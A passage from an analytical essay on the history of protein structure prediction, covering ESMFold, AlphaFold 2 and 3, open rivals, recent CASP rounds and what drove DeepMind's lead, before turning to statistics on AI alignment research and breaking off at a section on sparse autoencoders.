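A large technology company could therefore enter the field and only reach the level of a good academic laboratory, so a company's resources did not guarantee a result like DeepMind's. Tencent's result does not show which of DeepMind's advantages mattered, because CASP does not record how many people or how much computing each team used. Tencent may have spent less on the problem.

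### ESMFold and the team behind it

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to do without the multiple sequence alignment. Searching for a protein's relatives is slow, and some proteins have hardly any. Alexander Rives's team at Meta instead trained a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, on tens of millions of protein sequences. The team hid about 15% of the residues in each sequence and trained the network to fill them in by minimising

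Loss = −Σ<sub>i∈M</sub> ln P(a<sub>i</sub> | visible residues)

where M is the set of hidden positions and a<sub>i</sub> is the true amino acid at position *i*. If the network gives the right amino acid a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0.

GREMLIN had also learned to predict each residue from the rest of the sequence, but it fitted a new set of couplings to every protein family. Meta's network used one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for all families. Its largest version had 15 billion parameters, while AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million. To fill in hidden residues well, a network has to learn the same linked mutations that co-evolution methods use.

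ESMFold, which Meta first described in 2022, replaces AlphaFold 2's alignment with a language model's representation of a single sequence but otherwise follows its design closely. A simplified version of AlphaFold 2's main network processes this representation, and a structure module like DeepMind's then places the atoms.

The team's 2023 paper in *Science* reports that ESMFold predicted the structure of a 384-residue protein in about 14 seconds on one graphics card, six times faster than a single AlphaFold 2 model. For short proteins, it could be up to 60 times faster. Neither figure includes the time saved by skipping the database search. ESMFold's average TM-score on CAMEO proteins was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 targets, which have fewer known relatives, ESMFold averaged 0.68, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2.

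The larger gap on the CASP14 targets suggests that the language model still needed related sequences. It had learned from them during training instead of looking them up, and it had learned less where few existed. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University said in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) that his team had found the first ESMFold not especially good at predicting unusual structures. These are common among metagenomic proteins, whose sequences biologists read from soil, seawater and other samples without growing the organisms.

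Speed was still valuable for large surveys. Meta predicted 617 million metagenomic structures in about two weeks on roughly 2,000 graphics cards, or about four seconds of one card's time per structure:

2,000 × 14 × 86,400 seconds / 617 million ≈ 3.9 seconds

The network was highly confident in about a third of them.

In 2023 Meta laid off the team of about a dozen scientists during a wider round of cost-cutting. Rives and several colleagues founded a start-up, EvolutionaryScale, and continued the work with funding from other backers. Rives is now head of science at Biohub, a non-profit biomedical institute created by Priscilla Chan and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In May 2026 Biohub released ESMFold2 with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures.

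### AlphaFold 2's code and database

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and trained weights in July 2021. It initially limited the weights to non-commercial use, but lifted that limit in January 2022. A week after releasing the code, DeepMind launched a public database it had built with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with about 365,000 structures, including those of almost every human protein, and had grown to more than 200 million a year later.

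For many biologists, the AlphaFold database was more useful than AlphaFold 2 itself, because they could look up a protein without running anything. Each entry includes AlphaFold 2's estimate of its accuracy for every residue. Users needed these estimates because only 58% of residues had confident predictions in DeepMind's first survey of human proteins. Many of the remaining residues lie in stretches that have no fixed shape.

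According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free reportedly caused friction within Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. In late 2021 Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company headed by Hassabis, to build on the research. DeepMind then had a sister company that could lose money if competitors got the same tools.

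### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute over its code

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicts only protein structures, but AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs.

To handle so many kinds of molecule, DeepMind replaced the structure module, which had treated each residue as a rigid triangle, with a diffusion model. This is the method behind many image generators. In training, the program takes a measured structure x, shifts every atom by a random amount, and asks a network D to recover the original:

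x<sub>noisy</sub> = x + σε, with the training loss |D(x<sub>noisy</sub>, σ) − x|<sup>2</sup>

Here ε is random noise and σ sets its size. The network learns to repair local chemistry when σ is small and to reconstruct the overall arrangement when σ is large. To make a prediction, the program starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise in many small steps, using what the rest of the network has inferred from the sequences. Different random starts can give different structures, so users often generate many and choose among them.

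AlphaFold 3 relies less on the MSA than AlphaFold 2 did. It also drops invariant point attention, and DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated examples instead. This fits the AlphaFold 2 ablations, where equivariance mattered less than many researchers had assumed.

Diffusion introduced a new fault, in which the network could predict helices in stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this by adding the previous version's predictions to the training data, because that version predicted long, loose loops for such stretches.

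The *Nature* paper described the method in detail but did not include the code. Scientists could use a free web server. At first it allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules, which ruled out testing a new drug candidate. DeepMind said it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

Hundreds of scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*. They argued that nobody could check or build on the results without the code, and that the journal had set aside its own code-sharing policy. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who had reviewed the paper, had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that they could make exceptions to the policy and that the paper described the method in detail. Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

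DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights, and the terms forbade using the predictions to train competing programs. DeepMind did not release the training code. Drug companies therefore still couldn't run AlphaFold 3 on their own projects or retrain it on their own data, the uses Isomorphic had most reason to protect.

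### The open versions

Several groups had begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the paper before DeepMind released anything.

| Program | Developer | First release | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco | September 2024 | Venture investors, including OpenAI |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | US federal research grants and an MIT health institute |
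| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Late 2024 | ByteDance |
| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | Member companies, many of them drug companies |

This time companies did much of the copying, and they had good reason to release the resulting programs openly. A drug company gains more from a predictor it can retrain than from selling one. A start-up can also become known by releasing an open program.

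Boltz-1 and Chai-1, early copies of AlphaFold 3, were not quite as good as the original. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* compared several programs on antibodies bound to their targets, called antigens. These complexes are among the hardest to predict. An animal makes new antibodies by shuffling and mutating pieces of its own genes, so an antibody and its antigen have no long shared history that could leave linked mutations. AlphaFold 3 outperformed both copies and AlphaFold 2, but it did much worse on complexes unlike any in its training data.

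In the same test, the chance that at least one model was right rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number generated, so going from 10 models to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. All the programs had trouble identifying the right model among those they generated.

Baidu's HelixFold-Multimer was still less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on complexes in general. *HelixFold-Multimer* (2024), the paper describing the program, uses DockQ, which scores the accuracy of a predicted interface between two chains from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 counts as roughly correct. HelixFold-Multimer reached that level on 57.8% of interfaces between different proteins, compared with 53.6% for AlphaFold 2.3 and 64.9% for AlphaFold 3.

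By 2026 the best open programs had overtaken AlphaFold 3 on some tasks. ByteDance trained Protenix-v1 on structures published up to September 2021, the same cut-off as AlphaFold 3, and gave it a similar size and computing budget. Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026) reports that Protenix-v1 did better on interfaces between proteins, including antibodies, while AlphaFold 3 remained better on small molecules and DNA.

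Later versions seem to have widened the gap on antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives these success rates on 172 antibody–antigen interfaces:

| Program | Interfaces predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% |

Tamarind Bio runs such programs for customers. It tested the three newer ones itself but took AlphaFold 3's figure from an earlier publication, so differences in the inputs or in the number of models generated may explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, since a gap of 28 percentage points is about 48 interfaces. The order of the three newer programs is less certain, since ESMFold2, for example, leads Protenix-v2 by about seven interfaces.

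The best closed system may be even further ahead. Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 that its drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with small molecules. The engine is proprietary, so outsiders cannot test it themselves. Sergey Ovchinnikov, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Callaway and Naddaf that ESMFold2's results on interacting proteins were impressive but not all that surprising, given Isomorphic's gains and those of open programs that Biohub had not compared it with.

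### Who led CASP15, CASP16 and CASP17

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15 (2023)* found no stand-out group among those that did. The best scores on single proteins came from PEZYFoldings, entered by the Japanese processor company PEZY Computing, and from UM-TBM and Yang-Server, entered by the Zhang and Yang laboratories. Most of the leading groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way, and many had put their effort into finding more related sequences and trying different alignments. For the first time, the assessors judged all single proteins together, whether or not a template existed, because AlphaFold 2 had made the distinction much less important.

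In 2024 Jianyi Yang's laboratory, which had helped to build trRosetta, took the first three places for single proteins. In CASP's *groups analysis*, its best entry had an average GDT_TS of 87.6 over 84 domains, just ahead of the fourth-placed entry, Zheng-Server, at 87.1. That entry averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the field, whereas AlphaFold 2 had averaged 2.65 in 2020. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group found the right fold for every target. AlphaFold 3 became available during the round, and many groups used it, particularly to choose among their models.

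Protein complexes were much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Most groups relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3. The best of them clearly beat DeepMind's default settings by improving the alignments, modelling only part of a chain, and generating very large numbers of models.

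The assessors ranked groups by their best model for each target and placed two university groups, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, highest. On antibodies, where AlphaFold was weakest, a team from Boston University and Stony Brook University was far ahead of everyone using it, with more than 60% of its predictions correct. The team relied mainly on older physics-based docking, in which a program tries a vast number of ways to fit two proteins together, rather than on AlphaFold. Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category* calls the team the winner for complexes as a whole, but which group won depends on the ranking used.

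The organisers designed CASP17, in 2026, around such weaknesses. They gave immune-system complexes their own category and asked experimenters for viral proteins, membrane proteins and very large assemblies. CASP lists 269 registered groups for the round, 74 of them automatic servers. The organisers first gave predictors a complex's sequences, then released its stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain, in a second stage.

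Mao and Yang list the joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin as first for single proteins, stoichiometry, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team also led among servers for complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA. Its program, EnsembleFold, widens the search for related sequences, runs several prediction engines side by side, and picks the best of their models. The centre adapted it to run on its Tianhe supercomputer.

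Wei Zheng, who leads the Nankai side, was the first author of the D-I-TASSER paper and had worked in Zhang's laboratory. The report is based on information from the centre and gives no scores, so the size of the team's lead is unclear. In 2024, Zheng's server came fourth for single proteins, half a GDT point behind first place.

### Who pays for CASP

CASP had nearly run out of money before that round. The US National Institutes of Health had long paid for the staff who collect the targets, process the models and run the website, but in 2025 it did not renew the grant. Moult then told the health news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to cover about 12 months. A volunteer known as boboviz (2025) quoted the news on the Rosetta@home message board and added that nobody had disclosed the amount.

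The gift kept CASP running but made it temporarily dependent on a company whose programs many entrants build on. This is unlikely to have affected the scores, which come from comparing models with measured structures. A sponsor could have more influence over which problems a test includes, but CASP17's categories show no sign of that, since they concentrated on tasks at which AlphaFold does poorly.

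### The end of the AlphaFold team

Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies confirmed the move. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, quotes the farewell message in which Jumper thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on someone six months out of a doctorate.

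In late July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. Some members had left the company, while others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to other projects within Google. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of those moves had happened more than a year earlier. The database and the prediction server stayed online. In August, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist.

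In *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, Moon (2026) linked AlphaFold's closure to Google's focus on Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. Such models can't yet replace specialised programs. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Tong Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested protein structure prediction by leading coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own code. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but they were much less accurate without this access. They were also barely better than chance at picking their best attempt.

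Researchers outside DeepMind took the news calmly. Moult called the decision "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. Marks, whose work on co-evolution had contributed to that success, would have done the same, saying, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

The team had met the goal it set itself, but other problems remained. Moult listed how proteins change shape and bind other molecules among those that "certainly aren't fully solved yet". He did not expect the team's break-up to slow progress, because other groups were already working on these problems. They could do so largely because DeepMind had published its methods. Researchers who want to build on Isomorphic's newer system have much less published information to start from.

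## What compute, talent and management each added

DeepMind had more computing power than the academic groups, paid higher salaries and organised its work differently. Because it had these advantages all at once, the CASP results can't show directly how much each contributed. But comparing the teams rules out some simple explanations for DeepMind's success.

DeepMind disclosed the size of its final training runs but not of its earlier experiments. For 2018, the table uses AlQuraishi's estimate of about ten people and the two years of development reported in *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures* (Feldman, 2018). The team size of 20 for 2020 comes from *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020). A card-day is one graphics card, or one core of a Google TPU, running for a day. Cards differ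 in speed, so only large differences in card-days are meaningful.

| Team and system | People | Computing | Years | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's laboratory, Rosetta, 2005 | 3 authors on the T0281 paper, many more on the code | About 150 processor-days per protein | 8 since the first paper | Fragments from the PDB | Within 1.5 Å for 5 of 16 small proteins |
| Zhang's laboratory, I-TASSER and QUARK, 2018 | 10 authors on the CASP11 paper | University clusters, total unknown | 12 since I-TASSER's first CASP | PDB templates and predicted contacts | Second in free modelling at CASP13 |
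| Xu's group, 2018 | 5 authors on the 2016 paper | Unknown | 2 since the first contact network | About 11,000 proteins | Right fold for 18 of 32 hard targets at CASP13 |
| DeepMind, AlphaFold 1, 2018 | About 10 | 160 card-days, earlier experiments unknown | 2 | 29,427 domains | First in free modelling at CASP13 |
| Yang's and Baker's laboratories, trRosetta, 2019 | Two laboratories | 45 card-days, earlier experiments unknown | Under 1 since CASP13 | PDB structures from before CASP13 | Slightly better than AlphaFold 1, but not in a blind test |
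| Baker's and Zhang's laboratories, 2020 | Unknown | About 56 card-days each | 2 since CASP13 | PDB and sequence databases | Scores of 90.8 and 67.9 at CASP14 |
| Tencent, tFold, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Score of 61.3 at CASP14 |
| DeepMind, AlphaFold 2, 2020 | About 20 | About 1,400 card-days per run, earlier experiments unknown | 2 since CASP13 | PDB and the network's own predictions | Score of 244.0 at CASP14 |
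| OpenFold, 2024 | 34 authors | About 2,100 card-days | 3 | PDB and AlphaFold 2's predictions | Equal to AlphaFold 2 for most purposes |

The number of researchers explains little of DeepMind's success. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi counts dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, against DeepMind's ten. Money alone also explains little. Large drug companies had far more reason than Google to want protein structures, and AlQuraishi notes that some hold private collections that rival or exceed the PDB for certain protein families, but they spent almost nothing on prediction methods.

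### Computing power and failed ideas

According to a post by the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, Baker's and Zhang's groups said at the CASP14 meeting that they had each trained their networks on about four graphics cards for a couple of weeks. That is about 56 card-days. AlphaFold 2's final run used roughly 25 times as much computing, but the post puts the gap at about a hundredfold.

A leading laboratory could probably have afforded more hardware. At the post's price of a little over £100,000 for 40 Titan graphics cards, 128 would have cost about £320,000. Williams writes that DeepMind had a reputation for hiring new PhDs at £250,000 a year. At that rate, a team of 20 would cost £5 million a year, probably at least as much as the computing. The Titan cards would not have fully replaced TPUs, however, because eight TPU cores shared 128 gigabytes of memory, whereas the largest graphics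 card the post's author knew of had 40 gigabytes, with an 80-gigabyte version just announced. The author, a doctoral student in protein modelling, thought that academic groups without suitable hardware would not even have considered a design like AlphaFold 2's.

The computing used for the final training run is a poor measure of DeepMind's advantage because, as Jumper told the start-up founders, the real cost of computing comes from testing ideas that fail. In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), he said that a machine learning researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well.

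OpenFold needed about 1,500 hours on a graphics card to reach 90% of its final accuracy, which is long enough to tell whether many changes help. If each idea needs one such test and one idea in ten works, finding one that works takes about 15,000 hours on average.

| | 4 cards | 128 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one test | 16 days | 12 hours |
| Tests in two years | 47 | About 1,500 |
| Ideas that work | About 5 | About 150 |

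In the same interview, Jumper compares AlphaFold 2 to a baseball team that scores with "18 doubles" instead of one or two home runs. By this calculation, a laboratory with four cards would have found only about five such improvements between CASP13 and CASP14. A careful group could do better by testing ideas on smaller networks first, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how many processors its team had. But if progress depends on many medium-sized improvements, the number of tests a team can run matters much more than the compute needed to train the final system.

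Jumper's remark about failed ideas implies that DeepMind's computers helped more than the modest final run suggests. The remark is more credible because he led the research and so has an interest in crediting ideas over hardware.

### Ideas and engineering

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network that predicted distances. The ideas were to predict a full distribution of distances, turn it into a potential, and correct that potential with a reference. He wrote that if he was right, academic groups should be able to improve substantially fairly soon.

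trRosetta's results allow a rough check of AlQuraishi's guess about what produced AlphaFold 1's lead. On the hard domains of CASP13, AlphaFold 1's average TM-score was 0.096 higher than that of Zhang's server. The basic version of trRosetta, which used predicted distance distributions much as AlphaFold did, closed 48% of that gap. Better alignments and a deeper network closed the rest. The agreement with AlQuraishi's guess is partly luck, because trRosetta had newer sequence databases and differed from Zhang's server in other ways.

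Contact predictions suggest a smaller role for engineering. AlphaFold's network was far deeper than Xu's, but the two predicted contacts about equally well on the hard targets of CASP13. For the highest-ranked long-range contacts, Xu's server had an F1 score of 0.233 and AlphaFold had 0.227 (F1 rewards both finding contacts and avoiding false ones). Xu's 3D models were clearly worse, with an average TM-score of about 0.47 against AlphaFold's 0.59. Much of AlphaFold's lead therefore probably came from how it used its predictions. However, contacts are a coarse test, and the deeper network may still have predicted exact distances better.

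As a competitor, Xu had reason to stress how similar DeepMind's 2018 approach was to other teams', but the contact scores support the point.

AlQuraishi also doubted that DeepMind could repeat its 2018 success, because the gain from bringing excellent engineers into a new field comes only once. DeepMind's gain in 2020 was much larger than its first. If it had only applied money and engineering to known ideas, the second gain would more likely have been smaller, so its own research must have contributed a good deal to AlphaFold 2.

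Jumper says one reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper told the team that it held six or seven papers' worth of ideas. When the team removed both recycling and invariant point attention, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 GDT points, according to Machine Learning Street Talk. That was the largest loss in any ablation, but only about half the gap between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 1. Jumper calls AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing beat systems built around human knowledge of a problem.

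Ideas and engineering are easier to separate in a finished system than in the work of finding one. At one stage, AlphaFold 2's network processed pairs of residues with a mixture of attention and convolutions, the image-processing layers that AlphaFold 1 had used. Someone deleted the convolutions without replacing them, and accuracy improved. The change was simple, but the team found it only because it could quickly train the smaller network and measure the result. AlQuraishi made the same point in 2018, writing that DeepMind would probably not have found its simple ideas without trying so many others.

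### The people on the team

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls the team's members the most important reason for its success. He warns against treating them as "substitutable" and thinks even a different group within DeepMind would probably have had a different result.

A comparison of DeepMind's two systems offers some support. The same company built both, and Jumper says that both networks learned from the same experimental structures, because the team kept newer ones for testing. But the second project had a new leader, Jumper. *Dr. John M. Jumper*, a profile from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, which bring laureates together with young scientists, credits the improvement to his leadership and his experience of simulating proteins. However, over the same two years the team doubled in size, used far more computing and learned from its first attempt, so his contribution is hard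 to isolate.

The combination of machine learning and structural biology skills clearly mattered. Jumper knew that the three backbone atoms of a residue form an extremely rigid unit, which someone who knew only machine learning might have missed. The triangles in the structure module came from this knowledge, and so did FAPE, the training score, which he considers more important than the equivariant attention that became famous. The team also had to decide which facts about proteins to ignore. A chain of 300 residues, with all its bonds intact, moves like a robot arm with about 900 joints, and small corrections to such an arm are hard to calculate. The team therefore let the network learn from the data how residues connect, a choice that a structural biologist might have resisted.

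Most of the team had no background in biology. Jumper told Williams that he had wondered whether to teach his colleagues what a protein was, but that after a year or more on the project they had mostly become structural biologists anyway. They still depended on outsiders at times. In March 2020 the team published predicted structures of coronavirus proteins, and a computational biologist wrote to them about three apparent errors in one of the structures, citing a 2006 paper. The team tried for a month to make the system produce the expected structure, but could not. Researchers had in fact misinterpreted the older experiment, and the prediction was almost entirely right.

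AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that academic laboratories almost entirely lacked well-paid research engineers, who make training work on large computers. Testing the whole AlphaFold 2 system daily, as DeepMind did, would have been a heavy burden for a few doctoral students. Universities have maintained a large code base for decades through RosettaCommons, but its members wrote much of that code alongside their own research.

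Salaried engineers weren't enough either. Tencent presumably had plenty of them, and its CASP14 entry scored below those of Baker's and Zhang's groups.

### Secrecy, credit and turnover

AlQuraishi's 2018 explanation for the academic groups' defeat starts with CASP's two-year cycle. Because of it, groups had come to guard their discoveries until each round's results were out. The field therefore learned from its members' work only once every two years, whereas machine learning researchers share results every few months. At DeepMind, ten people could presumably share their findings with one another immediately.

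There is evidence that groups duplicated work. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* lists three systems that moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances for CASP13: Xu's, AlphaFold and DMPfold, which came from David Jones's group. Xu's system seems to have been developed separately from the other two, which may have been linked because Jones advised DeepMind.

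After CASP13, the field knew how AlphaFold 1 worked, and three leading academic groups, Baker's, Zhang's and Xu's, each spent the next two years building roughly the same system. The Oxford post says that Baker's and Zhang's groups used similar pipelines at CASP14, both with many ideas from AlphaFold 1. *Deep template-based protein structure prediction* compares Xu's server with theirs on 58 targets that had templates. By TM-score, Xu's server did better than Zhang's on 28 targets and better than Baker's on 24, so the three were nearly equal.

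DeepMind was no more open with its competitors than the academic groups were. Its advantage was a team large enough to try many approaches itself, so sharing within the company was sufficient.

In his 2020 post, AlQuraishi puts less emphasis on secrecy and more on how each team was organised. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work and stayed in the same job for years, while students and postdocs leave a laboratory at about the time they have mastered its methods. DeepMind's researchers also worked towards one result. Their CASP14 abstract had 18 joint first authors, which AlQuraishi attributes to incentives "wholly foreign to academia". A doctoral student or postdoc needs a first-author paper to get the next job. If a university group had come up with the ideas in AlphaFold 2, its members would have had good reason to publish them as six or seven papers, and less reason to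 spend two years combining them into one system.

The same incentives affect which ideas people give up. DeepMind built its equivariant attention in 2018, tried to improve it, saw no gain and moved on to other parts of the network. An academic whose thesis was on equivariance would have found it much harder to move on.

Williams reports that DeepMind worked in six-month cycles, much shorter than an academic grant. The first three months usually brought no progress, and Jumper says that "some despair would set in, every single time". But the company protected individual researchers, who did not lose a publication or a job application over three bad months.

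The team also aimed to make predictions that experimenters could use, not just to come first. Jumper said, "it's not our goal to be good in a relative sense". Zhang's server had won several rounds while free modelling hardly improved, so a group that judged itself by its rank could easily have settled for too little. CASP gave DeepMind an absolute measure as well as a ranking. Moult, who runs CASP and has accepted interim funding for it from DeepMind, told Scientific American that the company's researchers chose a problem on which they could "genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded.

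AlQuraishi is well informed but not neutral. He competed in 2018 with RGN, and DeepMind published an equivariant network before his group had finished its version. Blaming the way academic research is organised is kinder to researchers than blaming their ability. He has since founded OpenFold, which gave academics the large shared project he thought they lacked. With 34 authors, OpenFold shows that he went too far in writing that academic groups can never coordinate like DeepMind. But its members were copying a design that already worked, so they could divide up the tasks without first agreeing on what to build.

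### What universities and public money supplied

One reply from the academic side is that public research had already done most of the work. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, measuring a structure takes about a year and $100,000, and the PDB held around 140,000 structures when the team built AlphaFold 2. At that rate, the whole archive would have cost about $14 billion. DeepMind lost $1.07 billion across all its work from 2016 to 2018. The company also relied on academic software, including HHblits and JackHMMER to search for related sequences and OpenMM for the final energy minimisation. In his Nobel lecture, Jumper (2024) thanked both the CASP community and the experimental biologists behind the PDB.

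This reply is right about why a solution was possible in 2020, but it does not explain why DeepMind found it first, since every other group could use the same structures and read the same papers. Anyone choosing between funding a company and funding a university laboratory needs to know why DeepMind was first, while the reasons a solution was possible matter more to a decision about funding a public archive.

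Universities also train the people whom companies hire. Jumper knew no chemistry when he began his doctorate in it and had to stay a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching, according to UChicago News' *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago*. A shortage of computing at the university pushed him towards machine learning and so helped produce the researcher who later led AlphaFold 2. Comparing CASP scores captures the harm that turnover of students and postdocs does to a laboratory's results, but not the benefit to their next employers. AlQuraishi says that this turnover is "as it should be", because training scientists is the main purpose of such a laboratory.

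He adds that fast, focused teams are good at answering questions but not at asking them, and that in most of biology the interesting part is defining the question. Protein structure prediction was an exception because academics had defined the problem decades earlier and built a test for it.

A fast team may also leave fewer ideas behind. AlQuraishi argues that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published partial solutions, some of them useful for other problems. Once DeepMind had solved the problem, a different solution was hard to publish. The loss is real but probably modest here, because the academic groups were already converging on one design before CASP14, and they got more new ideas from DeepMind's 2021 paper than from their own work in the previous two years. AlQuraishi would not have given up AlphaFold 2 to have the lost alternatives.

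### Advantages that depended on one another

Computing and staff are the hardest factors to separate, because each is of little use without the other. The 1,500 tests in the calculation above require 1,500 ideas. In a team of 20, each person would have to think of and program one every ten days for two years. Three researchers would each have to do so every day and a half, so a small laboratory could not have made good use of 128 cards even if someone had donated them. But 20 people sharing four cards would have spent most of their time waiting.

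The effects of talent and management are nearly as hard to separate. DeepMind's salaries, computers and fame from AlphaGo helped it recruit people who could have worked elsewhere, and its shared goals let them combine their work. Nobody has observed the same people under academic incentives, or a typical academic group under DeepMind's. The closest case is Alexander Rives's protein team, which continued its research at a start-up and then a non-profit institute after Meta laid it off. This suggests a good team can survive a change of employer, but each new employer also gave it money and a common project.

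Figures for Tencent's staff and computing would help most in separating the effects of compute, talent and management. If Tencent had spent as much as DeepMind, its weaker result would be evidence that talent or management made the difference. If it had assigned five engineers for six months, the result would be little evidence of either.

### How many years DeepMind saved

AlQuraishi's earlier forecasts give one way to estimate the time saved. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalls that in 2018 he expected a median GDT_TS of between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only about ten years after CASP13. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, about eight years early. He had also expected the median backbone error to fall to 4 Å by 2022, and did not expect it to reach 1.6 Å, AlphaFold 2's result, before the end of the decade.

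These were one researcher's guesses, but the other CASP14 entries suggest that they were reasonable, since AlQuraishi judged that the next best group was about on course for his 2022 figure. That group's median error, leaving out the worst 5% of residues, was 2.8 Å, compared with AlphaFold 2's 0.96 Å. His forecast implies that the error would fall from 4 to 1.6 Å in about eight years. If the runner-up had improved at the same rate, it would have needed

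8 × ln(2.8 / 0.96) / ln(4 / 1.6) ≈ 9 years

to match AlphaFold 2. At twice that rate, it would have needed about five.

The faster rate is more plausible. Janet Thornton told Marx that progress at CASP had been slow for many years but began to speed up with machine learning around 2016. AlQuraishi also concluded that the problem was in some ways easier than researchers had thought. If so, another group would probably have solved it sooner than he had forecast, and part of the time DeepMind appears to have saved is due to his overestimate of the difficulty. But the runner-up in 2020 had borrowed ideas from AlphaFold 1. Without DeepMind, the academic groups might have started further back, perhaps by as much as the two years' progress that AlphaFold 1 had added to the trend.

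DeepMind's entry seems to have brought the result forward by about four to nine years, with the lower half of that range more likely. The runner-up's scores make it unlikely that the field would otherwise have needed decades. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said that the result came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted", but he was describing people's expectations.

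## Four alignment projects inside and outside AI companies

Researchers at universities, independent non-profits and AI companies often write alignment papers together. Most available figures cover AI safety as a whole, which also includes work on misuse and reliability.

### People, papers and computers

Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. That estimate is the total staff of known organisations, so it probably misses many university researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 1,282 safety papers in 2025 at the venues it surveyed (6.4% of accepted papers), up from 34 (0.5%) in 2020. That would be more than two papers for each of the 600, which means many other people must have contributed.

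Most safety papers have no visible link to the organisations that specialise in the subject. Of the 954 accepted at two of the main machine learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 had authors or funding from the leading AI companies, the safety non-profits or their philanthropic funders. University groups probably wrote most of the rest.

Company researchers often co-write or supervise papers that someone else leads. At the three largest conferences from 2019 to 2026, MATS, a non-profit fellowship programme, led 48 safety papers, Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46 by a generous count, and Google DeepMind led 42. But DeepMind took part in 107 papers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 74, and Anthropic in 51. These counts leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where companies and non-profits publish much of their work.

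The companies have a clearer lead in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five companies with six leading American universities and finds that the companies' work on safety and reliability has more citations in total. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, uses a different definition of safety research. It lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of articles, and ranks Carnegie Mellon first when counting only highly cited ones.

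Computing is much less evenly spread than authorship. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that US federal funding for non-defence academic research on AI was $1.5 billion, the same amount that Google spent on DeepMind alone. These figures are several years old and measure money rather than graphics cards. Still, OpenFold's 44 cards were a lot for a university project, and it needed donors for its computing.

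Companies also control access to their strongest models. Outsiders can pay to use these models and sometimes to train them further, but usually cannot examine their internal activity or get earlier versions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to read from the activations which concepts the model is using, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations.

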